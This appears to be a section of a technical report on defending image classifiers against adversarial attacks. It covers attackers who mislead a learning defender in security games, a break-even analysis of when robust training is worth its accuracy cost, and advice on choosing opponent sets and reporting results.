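Good records can still mislead, because the attacker may have produced them on purpose. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo et al., 2019) analyses this in security games, where a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker then picks one. In the paper's example, one guard protects two places, A and B. A successful attack gains the attacker 3 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses 1 in either case.

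If the defender knows these values, the best plan is to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75. Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were also worth only 1. The defender learns this false value and splits the guard's time evenly, and the attacker's expected gain from A doubles to 1.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in these games can always do best by misleading the defender into playing the maximin strategy, which protects against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to more general games and show that the attacker can always compute a nearly optimal set of false values.

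Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever. Under that assumption, the defender of an image classifier seems to end up, at worst, with adversarial training, which is the standard defence and the counterpart of the maximin strategy. But they note that the attacker could gain even more by switching back to its true preference. In the VGG results, an attacker who posed as anti-semantic until the defender had retrained, and then made semantic attacks, would face a network with 23.8% accuracy instead of 46.4%.

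Gan and colleagues also propose a remedy: deviating slightly from the plan that looks optimal. In their example, if the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who wants to keep up the pretence has to attack B, and gains only about 0.5. Hedging in strategic training is a similar idea, since it stops the attacker from fully controlling what the defender prepares for. It is unclear whether hedging would remove the incentive to deceive.

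### When robustness is worth its cost

The argument for considering a narrower set of opponents rests on the drawbacks of adversarial training. Ehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge the objection to it, which is that a guess about an opponent's motives can be wrong. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, question an assumption both sides share, that the defender needs a robust network at all.

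They compare a normal model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by $z$, when a fraction $p$ of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, that no attack on the robust one does, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then better only if

$$z < A\,p$$

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

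The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments are far from this. Adversarial training lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 45.5%. It reduces total errors only if more than 13.3 / (13.3 + 45.5), or about 23%, of all images are attacks. If only 1% are, an error caused by an attacker must do about 29 times as much harm as an ordinary one for adversarial training to reduce total harm.

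Narrowing the set lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Against an anti-semantic opponent, adversarial training of VGG is worthwhile if at least 27% of images are attacks. For strategic training against that opponent, the threshold is 22% or lower, assuming that the network is at least as accurate on clean images as under attack. The harm that errors do therefore matters more here than the choice between the two defences, and some errors can be far more harmful than others. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake, which an honest customer may repay but a fraudster will move abroad.

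Raff and colleagues also doubt that attackers often have white-box access, which all the accuracies above assume. Someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm, such as changing a patient's medical record instead of the scan. They consider attacks with partial or minimal knowledge of the model realistic but less effective, and cite tests in which attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Products that customers run themselves are an important exception. The anti-virus product Cylance was vulnerable because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer its list of trusted files. Raff and colleagues regard robust training as one of the few workable defences for such products.

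Many of their alternatives leave the model unchanged. A company can require a credit card or a key to submit images, add hand-written rules, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. They recommend random audits to every company, attacked or not, because checking a sample of predictions by hand gives an upper bound on $p$. If an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen images finds no mislabelled ones, successful attacks very probably affect less than 0.3% of inputs. Any errors the audit finds provide pairs of true and wrong labels, which a defender needs to estimate an opponent's preferences.

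Parts of this argument are weakly supported. The attack rates that Raff and colleagues assign to different scenarios are their own judgement, and known attacks are scarce partly because some go unreported. They put the computation needed for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of normal training, whereas Ehrenberg and colleagues measured about five times for adversarial training of ResNet18 and about eight times for strategic training.

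Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models, after a risk assessment, for the highest-risk models of governments and their suppliers, of companies whose models other companies build on, and of organisations such as banks where a successful attack is very profitable. They add that knowledge of the specific problem can make a defence stronger and cheaper, which is close to the argument for strategic training. But attackers of governments and banks are also the most capable of finding a gap and waiting to exploit it. The defenders who most need robustness can therefore least risk guessing the attacker's motives, unless the attacker cannot profit from the neglected labels at all.

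### Choosing a set and reporting the results

The defender should start with an audit and an estimate of what each kind of error costs. If the break-even calculation favours a normal network, access controls and continued audits are the better investment. Otherwise, the choice of opponent set depends on the evidence:

| Evidence about the opponent | What to train against |
|---|---|
| The attacker can profit only from certain labels, as a seller profits only from a higher quality grade | The matrix of exactly those labels |
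| Someone checks the labels, and an attacker who is noticed gains nothing | The full semantic matrix |
| Errors within the category are useless to the attacker, as when someone hides that a photograph shows a private scene | The full anti-semantic matrix, with a hedge if the categories are doubtful |
| Records of past attacks, but no known motive | The labels in the records, with a large hedge |
| The attacker gains from any error, or the motive is unknown | Every wrong label (adversarial training) |

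The first three rows rely on what an attacker can use, which is hard to fake. Records of past behaviour justify less confidence because they are easier to fake. In every row but the last, the defender should also train an adversarial baseline, measure the gain and the loss on their own network, and check that the guess about the attacker is likely enough to be right. The thresholds of 63% and 65% apply to one VGG network on one dataset.

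A single strategic accuracy is not enough for anyone else to judge the result. The defender should report:

- clean accuracy, for the chosen network and for a normally trained one;
- adversarial accuracy, corrected downward if a restricted attack found more errors than the untargeted one;
- strategic accuracy against the expected opponent, with the list of categories and the rule for failed attacks;
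- strategic accuracy against the opponent who wants all the other labels, next to the same figure for adversarial training;
- the average gain of the opponent, if some labels are worth more than others.
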